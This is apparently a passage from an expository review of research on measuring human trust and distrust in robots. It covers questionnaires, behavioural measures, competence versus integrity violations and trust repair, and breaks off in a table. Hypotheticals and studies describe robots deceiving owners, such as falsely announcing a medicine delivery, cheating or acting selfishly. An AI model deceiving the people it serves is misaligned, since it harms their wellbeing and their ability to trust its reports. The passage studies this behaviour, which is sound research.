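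Malle and Ullman acknowledge that the subscales overlap. Correlations between them are often above .50, and statistical analyses usually sort people's ratings into only two groups, performance and moral. Those two groups are enough to distinguish Edith's distrust from Frank's. It would be riskier to conclude from a small gap between two moral subscales that an owner thinks her robot is kind but insincere.

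Annoyance may explain part of the overlap. Someone who is angry about a missed dose may rate the robot lower on everything, much as people who thought the lamp-like Advisor had conspired against them also rated it less competent. Low scores on both factors therefore don't show that an owner holds both kinds of distrust. Ratings from before the failure help researchers see which score fell further. Malle and Ullman have a ten-item short form for repeated use, because people who fill in the same 20 items repeatedly may stop thinking about their answers.

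A more direct test would present two groups of owners with the same missed delivery, then tell one group that a sensor had failed and the other that the maker had programmed the false announcement. If the MDMT works as intended, moral trust should fall much further in the second group. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) offers a hint of such a pattern. Moral trust fell significantly after a violation and performance trust did not, but only 14 participants provided usable data.

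### An older scale that mixes the two

Researchers who want a ready-made questionnaire often choose one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate its 12 statements from 1 to 7. The first five are meant to express distrust. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) lists them: the system is deceptive, it acts underhandedly, the user is suspicious of its "intent, action, or output", the user is wary of it, and its actions will cause harm or injury.

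Only the first two statements clearly concern deception. A person can be wary of a robot, or expect harm from it, simply because it drops glasses. The statement about suspicion covers intent, action and output together, so Edith could agree with it because she doubts the robot's grip and Frank because he doubts its motives. The seven trust statements also mix honesty with competence, with "The system has integrity" next to "The system is reliable". One of them is "I am familiar with the system", so an owner's score could rise just because she has had the robot for a year.

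The mixture comes from how the scale was developed. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) asked 120 people how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or to distrust. Words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of about −.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposites and that one scale could measure both. However, the correlations were between the words' average ratings, so they show that "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings, but not whether one person can both trust and distrust the same machine.

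According to the HRI Scale Database, the scale also has no stated definition of trust, and its developers turned words into statements without making clear whether they tested the statements. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues later tested them in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), where they showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car. Each person saw one of them perform well and the other badly. The answers fitted two separate scores, for trust and distrust, much better than a single one, though one of the usual measures of fit was still outside the range the researchers had set. The two scores correlated at −.70. The researchers also say the split may partly reflect wording, since all the distrust items are negative and people sometimes misread negative statements.

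Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and never combining them. This helps to tell an owner who has no opinion yet from one who has a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show what the reason is. The bad chatbot in their videos gave wrong answers to simple questions, such as that the sky is brown. These answers raised the average distrust score from 2.31 to 4.81, almost as high as the 4.95 for a car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Neither video's description suggests an intention to mislead, so a high distrust score on this scale is poor evidence that a person suspects deception.

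### Asking about suspicion itself

A low moral trust score on the MDMT doesn't prove that a user suspects the robot of deception. Some owners think of a robot as an appliance, like a kettle, that can't be sincere or insincere. They may tick "Does Not Fit", which Malle and Ullman say people do more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items. But an owner who overlooks that option, or feels she ought to give a number, may put 0 for "sincere" and mean only that the word doesn't apply. Her score would be the same as that of another owner who puts 0 because he thinks the robot lies.

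Suspicion in Bobko and colleagues' sense also needs uncertainty and active thinking, which the MDMT doesn't ask about. Bobko and another researcher in the Air Force programme, Odle-Dusseau, helped to fill the gap with a questionnaire on state-level suspicion. Calhoun and colleagues describe how its developers collected items from earlier research, interviewed five students about times they had become suspicious while using a computer, and tried out a first version on 52 bank employees. The revised version has 20 items:

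| What the items cover | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived malicious intent | 6 | "I felt like I was being taken advantage of." |
| Uncertainty | 5 | "I was uncertain as to what was really going on" |
| Active thinking | 4 | "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual." |
| General suspicion | 5 | "I was on my guard when interacting with this entity." |

Most of the items on malicious intent measure it only indirectly. Four of the six are reassuring statements with reversed scoring, such as "I felt they would be up-front with me." Someone who disagrees may lack confidence in the other side without believing that it means any harm. Another item is about being very concerned by some of what happened, and a jammed gripper could cause concern. Only the item about being taken advantage of plainly describes hostile treatment. For the military convoy experiment, the researchers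 adapted the wording to include a much clearer item: "I felt like I was intentionally being misled".

In that experiment, the 20 items together were consistent (an alpha of .92, where 1 is the maximum), but the thinking items were less consistent (.65). An analysis supported scoring the four groups of items separately, but the fit was marginal and the groups correlated with one another at .57 to .78.

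The experiment also tested how the pattern of advice affected suspicion. Depending on the condition, the automated adviser always recommended the best of three routes, always recommended the worst, or recommended the best, middle and worst routes twice each. Suspicion was highest when the advice was always bad, although the researchers had predicted that unpredictable advice would arouse the most. The conditions differed most in perceived malicious intent and did not differ significantly in the amount of active thinking.

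Calhoun and colleagues conclude that the quality of advice matters more than its consistency. If so, the questionnaire might partly measure poor performance, like the distrust items in the older scale. But participants may also have had good reason to suspect deception. An adviser choosing at random would have only a 1 in 729 chance of picking the worst of three routes six times in a row. A saboteur would do it every time, and the training had warned everyone about hackers. A program that ranked the routes in reverse by mistake would also do it. A comparison group without the warning would help show how much of the suspicion came from bad advice alone.

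Averaging the items is also a problem, because the definition requires uncertainty, perceived malice and active thinking all at once, and in an average a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose an owner who is trying to find a fault answers on a seven-point scale and averages 6 for uncertainty, 6 for thinking, 2 for malicious intent and 3 for general suspicion. Another owner, who has seen the line of code that produces the false announcements, averages 2, 1, 7 and 5 on the same measures. Across the 20 items, both average 4.05. By the definition neither is suspicious, because the first perceives little malice and the second is neither uncertain nor actively thinking about it. To find people who are suspicious, researchers need to look for high scores on all three components.

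Temperament affects the answers too. The same programme produced a separate questionnaire about how people would react in 11 everyday situations, such as receiving too little change in a shop or finding a stranger with a clipboard at the door. In a survey of more than 500 students, those who scored higher on it also tended to score higher on neuroticism and paranoia. If an owner is also suspicious of cashiers and callers, her distrust of a robot may reflect her temperament more than the robot's behaviour, although the robot may still be deceiving her.

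### What behaviour can reveal

People may not know or admit what they feel, so researchers also watch what they do. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed 33 recent experiments on trust in robots and found four common approaches. Researchers count how often people take over a task from the robot, let them choose who should do it, look for changes in how they behave around the robot, or see whether they follow its advice.

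Refusing advice is the most common measure of trust in a robot's performance, but either kind of distrust can lead someone to refuse. In one experiment in the survey, a robot told people where to turn in a maze they couldn't see. Eventually it became obvious that they were going in circles, and the researchers measured how long people kept obeying. Those who stopped may have thought the robot was lost or that it was tricking them, and the measured time doesn't distinguish between the two.

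Law and Scheutz found only one experiment whose behavioural measure concerned social trust alone. It measured whether people would tell a robot an embarrassing story and give it their login details for a website. Even this measure is ambiguous. A person may withhold a password because the robot's maker might misuse it, or because they doubt the robot is competent enough to secure it against theft.

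People can also comply with a robot they rate poorly. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people visit a home companion robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice on a plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its mistakes had little effect on whether they complied. The kind of request mattered more, such as whether its effects could be undone.

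The visitors may have complied out of politeness, or because they assumed the researchers wouldn't let anything bad happen during the experiment. In either case, their obedience is weak evidence of what they thought of the robot. Similarly, a woman who still takes her tablets from the tray each morning may thoroughly distrust the robot but have no other way of getting them.

Checking is more informative than refusing, because suspicious people are still collecting evidence. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 32 air force officers who each supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated missions. Hackers attacked the vehicle in some of them. An automated sentinel was supposed to warn of attacks, but sometimes missed one or gave a false alarm. Malicious intent was central to the study's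 design, as it is to the theory of suspicion in an earlier paper on the research, *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* (2017).

The officers grew more suspicious when an attack came with an alert, but not when an alert came alone. When an attack came without an alert, they also grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions in this case varied widely. Gay and colleagues classed 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and another 21.9% as over-reliance. After false alarms, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable.

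The officers seem to have had good reason to become suspicious, since attacks aroused their suspicion and mere alarms did not. Even so, their suspicion was associated with slower and poorer decisions overall. It may have distracted them, but an attack that the sentinel missed was also the hardest problem they faced, and a hard problem can cause both suspicion and mistakes. The over-reliance shows that a more suspicious group can still include people who leave too much to the machine.

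Users may check on a robot because they suspect deception or because they think it unreliable. Gay and colleagues compared attacks and alerts, not attacks and ordinary breakdowns, and an officer who thought the vehicle had a loose cable might also have asked for more information. The woman who looks in the tray each morning could be worried about the gripper or about the truth of the announcement. Asking who receives the delivery log would be stronger evidence of suspicion. So would checking only when the robot can't see her, since someone who merely thinks a machine unreliable has no need to hide the check from it.

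Retaliation can also be a sign of suspicion, since people rarely punish a machine for being incapable. Law and Scheutz describe a game in which players could hit back at a robot that had broken a promise not to use a damaging move. But hitting back could also help a player win, so a researcher who wants to detect resentment should design the game so that retaliating puts the player at some disadvantage.

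Measuring brain activity or hormones does not resolve these ambiguities because, as with Pepper, both can change when a person is merely stressed or puzzled.

### Open questions before direct ones

The simplest way to learn what people think happened is to ask them, but the question can suggest an answer. An owner who has been blaming a sensor may start to suspect the maker when asked whether the robot is deceptive. Calhoun and colleagues worried that repeated questions about suspicion would create it, so each person in the convoy experiment filled in the suspicion questionnaire only once, after the first, third or last test route, chosen at random.

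Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is with robots, but another experiment in the Air Force programme shows that suspicion can spread through conversation. Thirty-one people watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. The viewers became more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly if the researchers had planted someone to voice suspicion. Interviewers should therefore see household members separately, preferably before they have discussed the failure with each other.

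Questions about competence can be leading too. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) describes a study of the industrial robot Baxter in which researchers asked participants "Do you feel Baxter was clumsy at times?" and whether it had given wrong instructions. A participant who thought Baxter was misleading people on purpose could say yes to the question about instructions and be mistaken for someone who found it incompetent. The researchers also asked "What would make you trust Baxter more?", which someone who doubted its competence might answer by asking for a steadier arm, and someone who suspected deception by asking who wrote the instructions.

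Open questions have worked in other studies. Heimann Saadon and colleagues never mentioned collusion, but 16 people described it. Law and Scheutz cite interviews in which even children distinguished between trusting a robot as they would a person and trusting it as a piece of technology. Researchers can also use a thought-listing task, in which people write down whatever went through their minds. One of the Air Force experiments used this task alongside the suspicion questionnaire.

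People may still keep their suspicions to themselves. In Sandoval's experiment, the players whose robot lost on purpose mentioned its odd behaviour more often in writing than in the interview. Some people may also be reluctant to accuse a robot in front of the person who brought it. If an owner doesn't mention deception, she may not have thought of it or may not want to bring it up, and a direct question at the end is the only way to find out which.

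### Measuring distrust of the medicine robot

Suppose a researcher visits the woman a week after the missed delivery. The researcher should come from outside the company that made the robot, or the woman may be guarded about the company. She already filled in the short form of the MDMT during the month when everything worked.

The researcher first asks the user what she has done differently since that morning. Secretly recording her behavior with the robot's camera would be a poor way to study suspicion, because it would give her good reason to be suspicious. The user says she now looks in the tray every day and has asked her daughter who can see the delivery log. Looking in the tray could indicate either kind of distrust, but asking about the log is a first sign that she is thinking about the people behind the robot.

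The researcher then asks the user an open question, "What do you think happened that morning?" If she says the gripper must have slipped, the researcher asks whether it could have been anything else. Her answer shows how certain she is and whether she has considered other explanations. The researcher writes down her exact words and notes whether she mentions anyone's purpose or gain, but doesn't suggest either.

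She fills in the short form again only after that, first about the robot and then about its maker. Malle and Ullman designed the MDMT for people as well as machines, so she can use it for both, although its wording may suit a company less well. Suppose her performance trust in the robot has fallen from 6 to 3, she has ticked "Does Not Fit" for most of the moral items about it, and her moral trust in the maker has fallen from 5 to 2. The robot's scores alone would point clearly to competence distrust, but the maker's scores suggest that she may also be suspicious of the company.

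She then answers the state suspicion items once, and each component gets its own score. If she scores high on uncertainty and thinking but low on malicious intent, she is still troubleshooting. If all three scores are high, she is suspicious. The direct question comes last so that it can't influence the other answers: "Do you think anyone wanted you to believe the tablets had come when they hadn't?"

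The researcher can then test what she has said by offering her a free sensor for the tray that shows whether the box has gone. She can get it from the robot's maker or from her pharmacist, and the researcher explains that the two sensors are equally accurate and easy to use. If she doubts only the robot's ability, she has little reason to prefer either, but if she thinks the maker hides failures, she should want the pharmacist's. She might also choose the pharmacist's because she likes the pharmacist, so the researcher should ask her the reason for her choice.

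## How each kind of violation changes trust

After failing to deliver the box one morning, the medicine robot may deliver the tablets correctly for weeks. How much trust its owner regains should depend on why she thinks the first delivery failed. She may see a competence violation, which is a breach of trust that seems to reflect a lack of ability, or an integrity violation, which seems to reflect a breach of principle, such as deliberately breaking a promise. There is good theoretical reason to expect later good behaviour to restore trust faster after an error than after a lie, but experiments with robots only partly support this.

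### Why a lie is harder to outweigh than an error

The psychologists Skowronski and Carlston set out the theory in 1987 and 1989 to explain how people form impressions of each other. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues summarise it in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021). In this theory, people weigh an act by how diagnostic it is, meaning how well it distinguishes one kind of person from another. People expect an honest person to tell the truth nearly always, but they know that a dishonest one also tells the truth when a lie would bring no advantage. A lie is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, while a true statement is only weak evidence of honesty. People make more allowance for lapses in ability, because even a strong chess player sometimes blunders. A brilliant game is stronger evidence of a player's ability than a blunder is, since a weak player hardly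 ever plays one.

As an invented example of how this could apply to robots, suppose competent robots fail 5% of the time and incompetent ones 40%. Suppose also that honest robots mislead their owners 1% of the time, perhaps to spare someone's feelings, and dishonest ones 20%. An owner who doesn't know which kind she has starts with even odds, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each thing the robot does.

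| | One failure, then ten successes | One deception, then ten honest acts |
|---|---|---|
| The bad act favours the bad kind of robot by | 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 | 0.20 ÷ 0.01 = 20 |
| Each good act favours the good kind by | 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.58 | 0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.24 |
| Ten good acts favour the good kind by | about 99 | about 8.4 |
| Final odds | about 12 to 1 that it is competent | about 2.4 to 1 that it is dishonest |

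After the failure and ten successes, the owner should be about 93% sure that her robot is competent. After the deception and ten honest acts, she should still be about 70% sure that it is dishonest. It takes five successes to cancel one failure and 15 honest acts to cancel one deception.

Most of this gap comes from the good acts. The deception lowers the odds two and a half times as much as the failure (a factor of 20 against 8), but ten successes restore them nearly twelve times as much as ten honest acts (a factor of 99 against 8.4). The dishonest robot in this example is honest four times out of five, so one more true report from a robot is only weak evidence that it is honest.

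The table's figures also depend on the owner catching every deception. If she notices only half of them, a dishonest robot will look honest 90% of the time and an honest one 99.5%. After one detected deception followed by ten apparently honest acts, the odds that the robot is dishonest would then be about 7 to 1. A missed delivery is usually easier to notice than a false report, which is another reason for her to be less reassured by a run of apparent honesty than by a run of successes.

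These effects depend on how often good and bad robots do each thing, not on lying being wicked. If people think that good robots fail only 1% of the time and poor ones 20%, a single failure has the same effect as the deception in the table. If honest robots often told white lies, like the one about Maria's husband, people would learn little about a robot by catching it in one.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how hard the task is. Delivering a box is routine, so even in the table one failure is stronger evidence than one success. Opening a stiff childproof bottle is harder. If competent robots manage it 60% of the time and incompetent ones 5%, a success favours competence by a factor of 12, while a failure favours incompetence by a factor of only about 2.4. One success then outweighs two failures, much like the chess player's brilliant game.

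### Making the violations equally costly

To test the theory, experimenters need an error and a betrayal that differ only in their apparent reason, and such pairs are hard to construct. For *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle recruited 798 people online and analysed the answers of 759. Each person read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane and rated it on the MDMT, which scores performance trust and moral trust separately. They then read that the robot's behaviour had changed and rated it again. About 25 people read each of the 32 versions.

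In the airport story, the robot selected suspicious travellers for full-body pat-downs. For reliability, it went from completing the task seven times in ten to completing it either every time or four times in ten. For capability, it began either working by itself or needing prompts from a supervisor. For ethics, it went from following most of the airport's procedures to either following all of them or disregarding them. For sincerity, it either gave the real reason for its choices or did not.

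Scores for reliability and capability rose and fell together, as did scores for ethics and sincerity. When Ullman and Malle analysed how much each of the 16 ratings had changed, they found two groups, one with all the performance items and one with all the moral items. The two kinds of trust therefore respond differently to what a robot does, but they are not fully separate, because evidence about one quality also changed the scores for others.

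The experiment gives little support to the idea that moral failings matter more than failures of competence. Whether the robot had improved or got worse explained 43% of the variation in the reliability scores and 39% in the capability scores, but only 17% in each of the moral scores. The change closest to deception, in which the robot concealed its real reason, had little effect on any of the scores. Perhaps readers thought that a security robot could have a good reason for not telling travellers why it had picked them out.

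It is also hard to say whether dropping from seven completed tasks to four is as serious as disregarding an airport's procedures. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a search game in which both violations lose the team the same number of points. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes the rules. A player and a robot search an area for hidden targets over ten rounds. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score. A red circle takes 100 points from the team and benefits nobody. A pink triangle also takes 100 points from the team, but gives 100 to whoever collects it. A robot that keeps collecting red circles therefore looks incompetent, while one that keeps collecting pink triangles looks selfish.

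In each round, the player must decide, before seeing what the robot has collected, whether to add its points to the team's. That decision measures reliance but not the reason for it, so the researchers also use the MDMT at the end.

About 100 people played the game online. Trivedi and colleagues report only that the moral violation significantly affected trust in preliminary results, without giving figures. They planned to repeat the test in a realistic simulated office, where the harmful target would be a fire. Players of the flat version had to memorise what each shape was worth, and someone who forgets that pink triangles benefit the robot can't tell that it is acting selfishly.

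Rezaei Khavas and Robinette later published fuller results in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy et al., 2025). Participants worked online with a robot that repeatedly committed either moral or performance violations. The moral violations did more damage to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again.

The result for willingness to collaborate is more important than the result for ethics ratings. We would expect a selfish act to lower ratings of a robot's ethics more than a clumsy one. But willingness to collaborate is not a moral rating, and people could just as easily have lost it over a robot that was bad at the task. The comparison between violations also includes people's reactions to what the robot did afterwards, because it responded to each violation in one of five ways, such as apologising or staying silent.

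In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) report a laboratory experiment in which integrity violations reduced moral trust more, while competence violations affected performance trust. This is good evidence that people distinguish between the two violations, but it doesn't show which one reduces overall trust in a robot more.

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, a small Danish experiment, offers only weak evidence for the asymmetry, although moral trust fell significantly and performance trust did not. Participants played a guessing game with a small humanoid robot as their teammate and could win or lose a chocolate. In the fourth of five sections, the robot was mean to them or suddenly played against them. The researchers compared their trust afterwards with their trust after the first section.

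The study had 14 usable participants, so the p-value of .07 for performance trust is poor evidence that this trust held steady. The researchers would have had to compare the two falls directly to show that moral trust fell further. All participants also went through the sections in the same order, and the robot described its own weaknesses just before it turned against its teammate. That description may have caused some of the change since the first section.

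### Harm by error and harm by choice

A robot can also let someone down on purpose without lying or gaining anything. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested this with 44 students, who each carried out two simulated military missions on a computer. A virtual partner led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a four-legged robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot.

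In each mission, the partner first steered the student safely past an explosive. After its next instruction, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, startling but harmless. In one mission, the partner then explained that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor "was too weak to detect the explosive". In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, although it knew this exposed the student to danger. The students rated their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points.

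| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The students gave the second rating before they knew why the explosion had happened. They marked their partner down mainly for ability, which fell about twice as much as benevolence or integrity. Because those two ratings also fell, an unexplained failure seems to lower moral trust somewhat, even before anyone mentions a motive.

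After hearing about the weak sensor, participants rated their partner's benevolence and integrity almost as highly as they had at first. Those who heard about the choice rated their partner somewhat higher on ability than before the explanation, even lower on benevolence, and about the same on integrity. The results were the same for robot and human partners.

Surprisingly, admitting to a weak sensor also raised the ability ratings. Kox and colleagues suggest that the phrase "I failed to advise you correctly" may have worked as an apology, which was missing from the other explanation. If so, the two explanations differed in more than the cause they gave. Some students also seem to have blamed the sensor but not the partner that relied on it. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect."

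The partner openly said what it had done and why, so its choice was not a deception. This may explain why integrity stayed level while benevolence fell, since one of the integrity items is about the partner's honesty. The medicine robot could lose trust in the same way if it said it had skipped the tablets to save its battery for the evening round. Its owner would have no reason to doubt its word, but she would have learned that it puts something else before her medicine.

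People liked the partner less when it had made a choice, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly. In Nagy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants were less willing to work again with a robot that had committed moral violations. The two experiments differed in many ways, and 44 students may have been too few to reveal a modest difference. People may also find a scout that takes risks to finish the mission more acceptable as a colleague than one that keeps the team's points for itself.

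On average, the students also gave lower ratings to whichever partner came second, although the experimenters stressed that it was a new one. They may have carried over some distrust from the first explosion, or just expected another.

### Experiments in which errors did more damage

The clearest evidence against a simple asymmetry comes from a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022). Its violations also cost participants equal amounts, this time in real money. Each of the 44 participants started with $50, which they believed they had earned by solving maths problems. In each of five rounds, they lent between $1 and $13 to a partner, either a person or a Nao robot, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes. The partner earned more by collecting more boxes, and could then share the earnings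 with the participant.

In rounds three and four, the runner let the lender down in one of three ways. It ran into buildings and wandered into areas without boxes (an ability violation), performed well but sent back less than it had promised (integrity), or mainly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share (benevolence). Every lender got the same amount back, whichever violation occurred.

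The ability violation had the largest effect on ratings of ability. Otherwise, the three violations did not differ detectably in their effects on ratings or on how much people later lent. Even ratings of integrity did not clearly fall more for a runner that broke its promise than for one that ran into buildings. The pattern was the same for humans and robots, although people lent more to the robot over time. But the experiment had only 44 people, about seven for each of the six combinations of partner and violation, so it could easily have missed real differences.

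*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a report on the laboratory's wider project, concludes that ability violations had much stronger effects than benevolence or integrity violations, the opposite of what one would expect if betrayal always hurt more. It also found that robots lost more trustworthiness than humans after a violation. A later paper, *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), reports that an ability violation by a robot dampened people's positive feelings more than the same violation by a human. These findings come from one group of researchers, so they don't independently confirm each other.

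People's expectations of machines could explain why errors damaged trust so much. Some people hold a belief called the perfect automation schema, that machines work almost without error. They expect a good robot's failure rate to be nearer 1% than 5%, so they infer as much about a robot from a failure as from a lie. If this explanation is right, the people who judge a robot's errors most harshly reason much as Skowronski and Carlston described, but assume that good robots fail less often.

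People may also care less about a machine's motives than a person's. Kox and colleagues cite Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded from a series of experiments that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If so, a broken promise and a crash that cost the same money should damage trust in a robot about equally. However, the students in the military missions gave the robot's stated reasons as much weight as the human's. Their partner had told them those reasons, whereas a lender in the maze game had to infer them from what the runner did.

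All these comparisons also measure trust too soon after the violation. In the invented example, the owner should be 89% sure that her robot is incompetent right after one failure and 95% sure that it is dishonest right after one deception, a difference that a five-point scale could hardly detect. The gap becomes large only after a run of good behaviour, which these experiments hardly include. The maze game had one round left after the violations. In the military missions, the students gave their last rating before they knew whether the partner's next instruction was sound.

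Most of the evidence concerns how far trust falls, whereas the theory is mainly about how well good behaviour restores it. The two-group test suggested for the MDMT, in which owners hear different causes for the same missed delivery, could also measure recovery if the robot then made ten correct deliveries and researchers recorded the owners' trust each day. If the theory holds for robots, the two groups' trust might differ only slightly at first, and the difference might grow with each correct delivery.

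Trust doesn't always recover easily after ordinary errors either. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe research by Xu and Howard in which errors at the start of an interaction typically led to a lasting decline in trust. They also cite Desai and colleagues, who found that trust fell more when a robot became unreliable after working well than when it had failed all along. In the calculation, one failure and ten successes give the same odds in any order. But people evidently give extra weight to first impressions and broken expectations, so an error can be harder to outweigh than it is in the table.

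### When one kind of trust affects the other

A person's overall trust in a robot depends on both its ability and its apparent intentions. Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, showed people videos of a Pepper robot playing a shell game with a human. In one study, with 155 people, the robot guessed the right shell either once or three times in four tries. In another, with 157, its intentions were either compatible with the player's or not. Greater competence and compatible intentions each raised trust. A single act can also improve one judgement while worsening the other, and a good impression of one kind can protect a robot from a bad impression of the other.

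In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) found that a harmless trick shifted people's ratings of a robot in opposite directions. Turkish ice-cream sellers often tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and pulling it away several times before handing it over. The researchers built a robot arm that did the same with a model cone, bouncing it from side to side, twisting it out of reach and swinging it in large arcs. Ninety people, who had not been warned about the tricks, each took a cone from the robot once with the teasing and once without.

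People enjoyed the teasing and rated the robot as slightly more competent when it teased, but also as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. They also felt less safe. The rise in competence was by far the smallest of these effects, with an effect size of .06 on a measure where .06 is medium and .14 is large. The effect size was .15 for ethics, .27 for benevolence, .36 for transparency and .50 for reliability. When the researchers analyzed short, medium and long teasing separately, they found no significant rise in competence for any of them.

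A playful deception can therefore make a robot seem both more skilful and less trustworthy, as when spectators thought a robot that cheated at Battleship was slightly more intelligent. But the largest loss was in reliability, which the MDMT counts as performance trust. Ullman and Malle found that reliability and capability scores moved together, whereas here reliability fell sharply and competence rose a little. Anyone who reported only the overall performance score would wrongly conclude that people thought less of the robot's skill.

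This makes sense if people took the words literally, because a robot that keeps pulling the cone away is unpredictable, however deftly it does so. People felt about equally unsafe whether or not they got the cone, so the tricks seem to have mattered more than not getting it. The result may not apply to more serious deceptions, since nobody in the experiment had anything to lose and the teasing was easy to recognise as a game.

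Manor and colleagues found that a robot's friendliness also raised trust in its judgement. They had 80 students search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a two-word code, taking turns with a robotic dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog was either good at finding useful cubes or found only one, and it was either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the students, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The inattentive dog kept its distance and showed no reaction.

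Each student then solved nine visual puzzles after seeing the dog's recommended answer to each. The dog was right on the first three, which were easy, but wrong on five of the later ones. The researchers counted how often students chose the same wrong answer as the dog. They also asked students how much they trusted the dog's ability (cognitive trust) and how close they felt to it (affective trust).

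Students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog followed its wrong answers about as often as those who had worked with a competent one, and reported similar cognitive trust. Only the dog that was both incompetent and inattentive lost much trust. The statistical evidence was fairly weak for the puzzles (p = .035 for the combined effect of competence and attentiveness) but strong for reported trust (p < .001).

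The students had noticed that the attentive dog was bad at searching. Some forgave it because they identified with it. "It was like me, I also do not get it right all the time," one said. Others took its attentiveness as a sign of technical ability: "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is." A robot that can follow a person and react to their success must be able to do some things well, but its attentiveness was poor evidence that it could solve visual puzzles, and it led students to wrong answers.

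Affective trust depended only on attentiveness. It averaged 3.5 out of 7 for the attentive dogs and 2.4 for the others, and finding more cubes did not significantly raise it. Friendliness may therefore increase people's confidence in a robot's abilities, even if competence does not increase their affection for it.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in which participants saw the expressive Pepper's errors as social violations. One difference is that the dog was attentive during the students' turns and made its mistakes during its own, so its mistakes didn't show that its attention was false, as Pepper's errors did. The researchers had also told the students that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, so the students had an innocent explanation for them.

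Affective trust also differs from moral trust. A robot can seem caring without being honest, and the students had no reason to think the dog was deliberately misleading them. An owner who is fond of her robot might excuse a false report as readily as these students excused a missed cube. Or, as Danaher's account of betrayal suggests, she might take it harder than a stranger would because she had thought the robot was on her side.

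## Repairing trust after a failure or a suspected deception

When the woman asks the medicine robot why her tablets are still in the tray, its answer may affect whether she relies on it again. Trust repair is whatever a robot or its maker says or does after a violation to restore trust. Most experiments on it compare short statements. University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes one in which 164 people checked boxes that a robot was loading onto a conveyor belt in a virtual environment. After picking a wrong box, the robot made one of four statements:

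| Statement | Example | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" | The robot was responsible and regrets it |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" | Something went wrong, but the robot was not responsible |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" | The error happened, and this is what it was |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time" | The robot fell short, though only by implication |

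A full apology accepts responsibility and expresses regret. A bare "I'm sorry" may express only regret, since people also say it to the bereaved.

How much fault a robot admits when it explains a failure depends on the cause it gives. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes two explanations for a parcel that went to the wrong room. In the short one, the robot says it mixed up the room numbers. In the long one, it says its cameras were smudged and that a member of staff has cleaned the lens. The long explanation puts less of the fault on the robot's judgement and gives the user a reason to expect better next time.

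Any of the four statements can be honest. If the woman's daughter put a spare box in the tray after the delivery, the robot's denial is true, and an apology would falsely admit fault.

### Apology and denial between people

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to act as managers hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that staff at her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version they said she had not known the tax rules, and in the other they said she had done it on purpose. The applicant either admitted the accusation, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

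The students could not know whether the accusation was true. In a second experiment, another 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales for the applicant's integrity and how likely the students were to hire her.

| Accusation and reply | Integrity, no ruling | Integrity, ruled guilty | Hiring, no ruling | Hiring, ruled guilty |
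|---|---|---|---|---|
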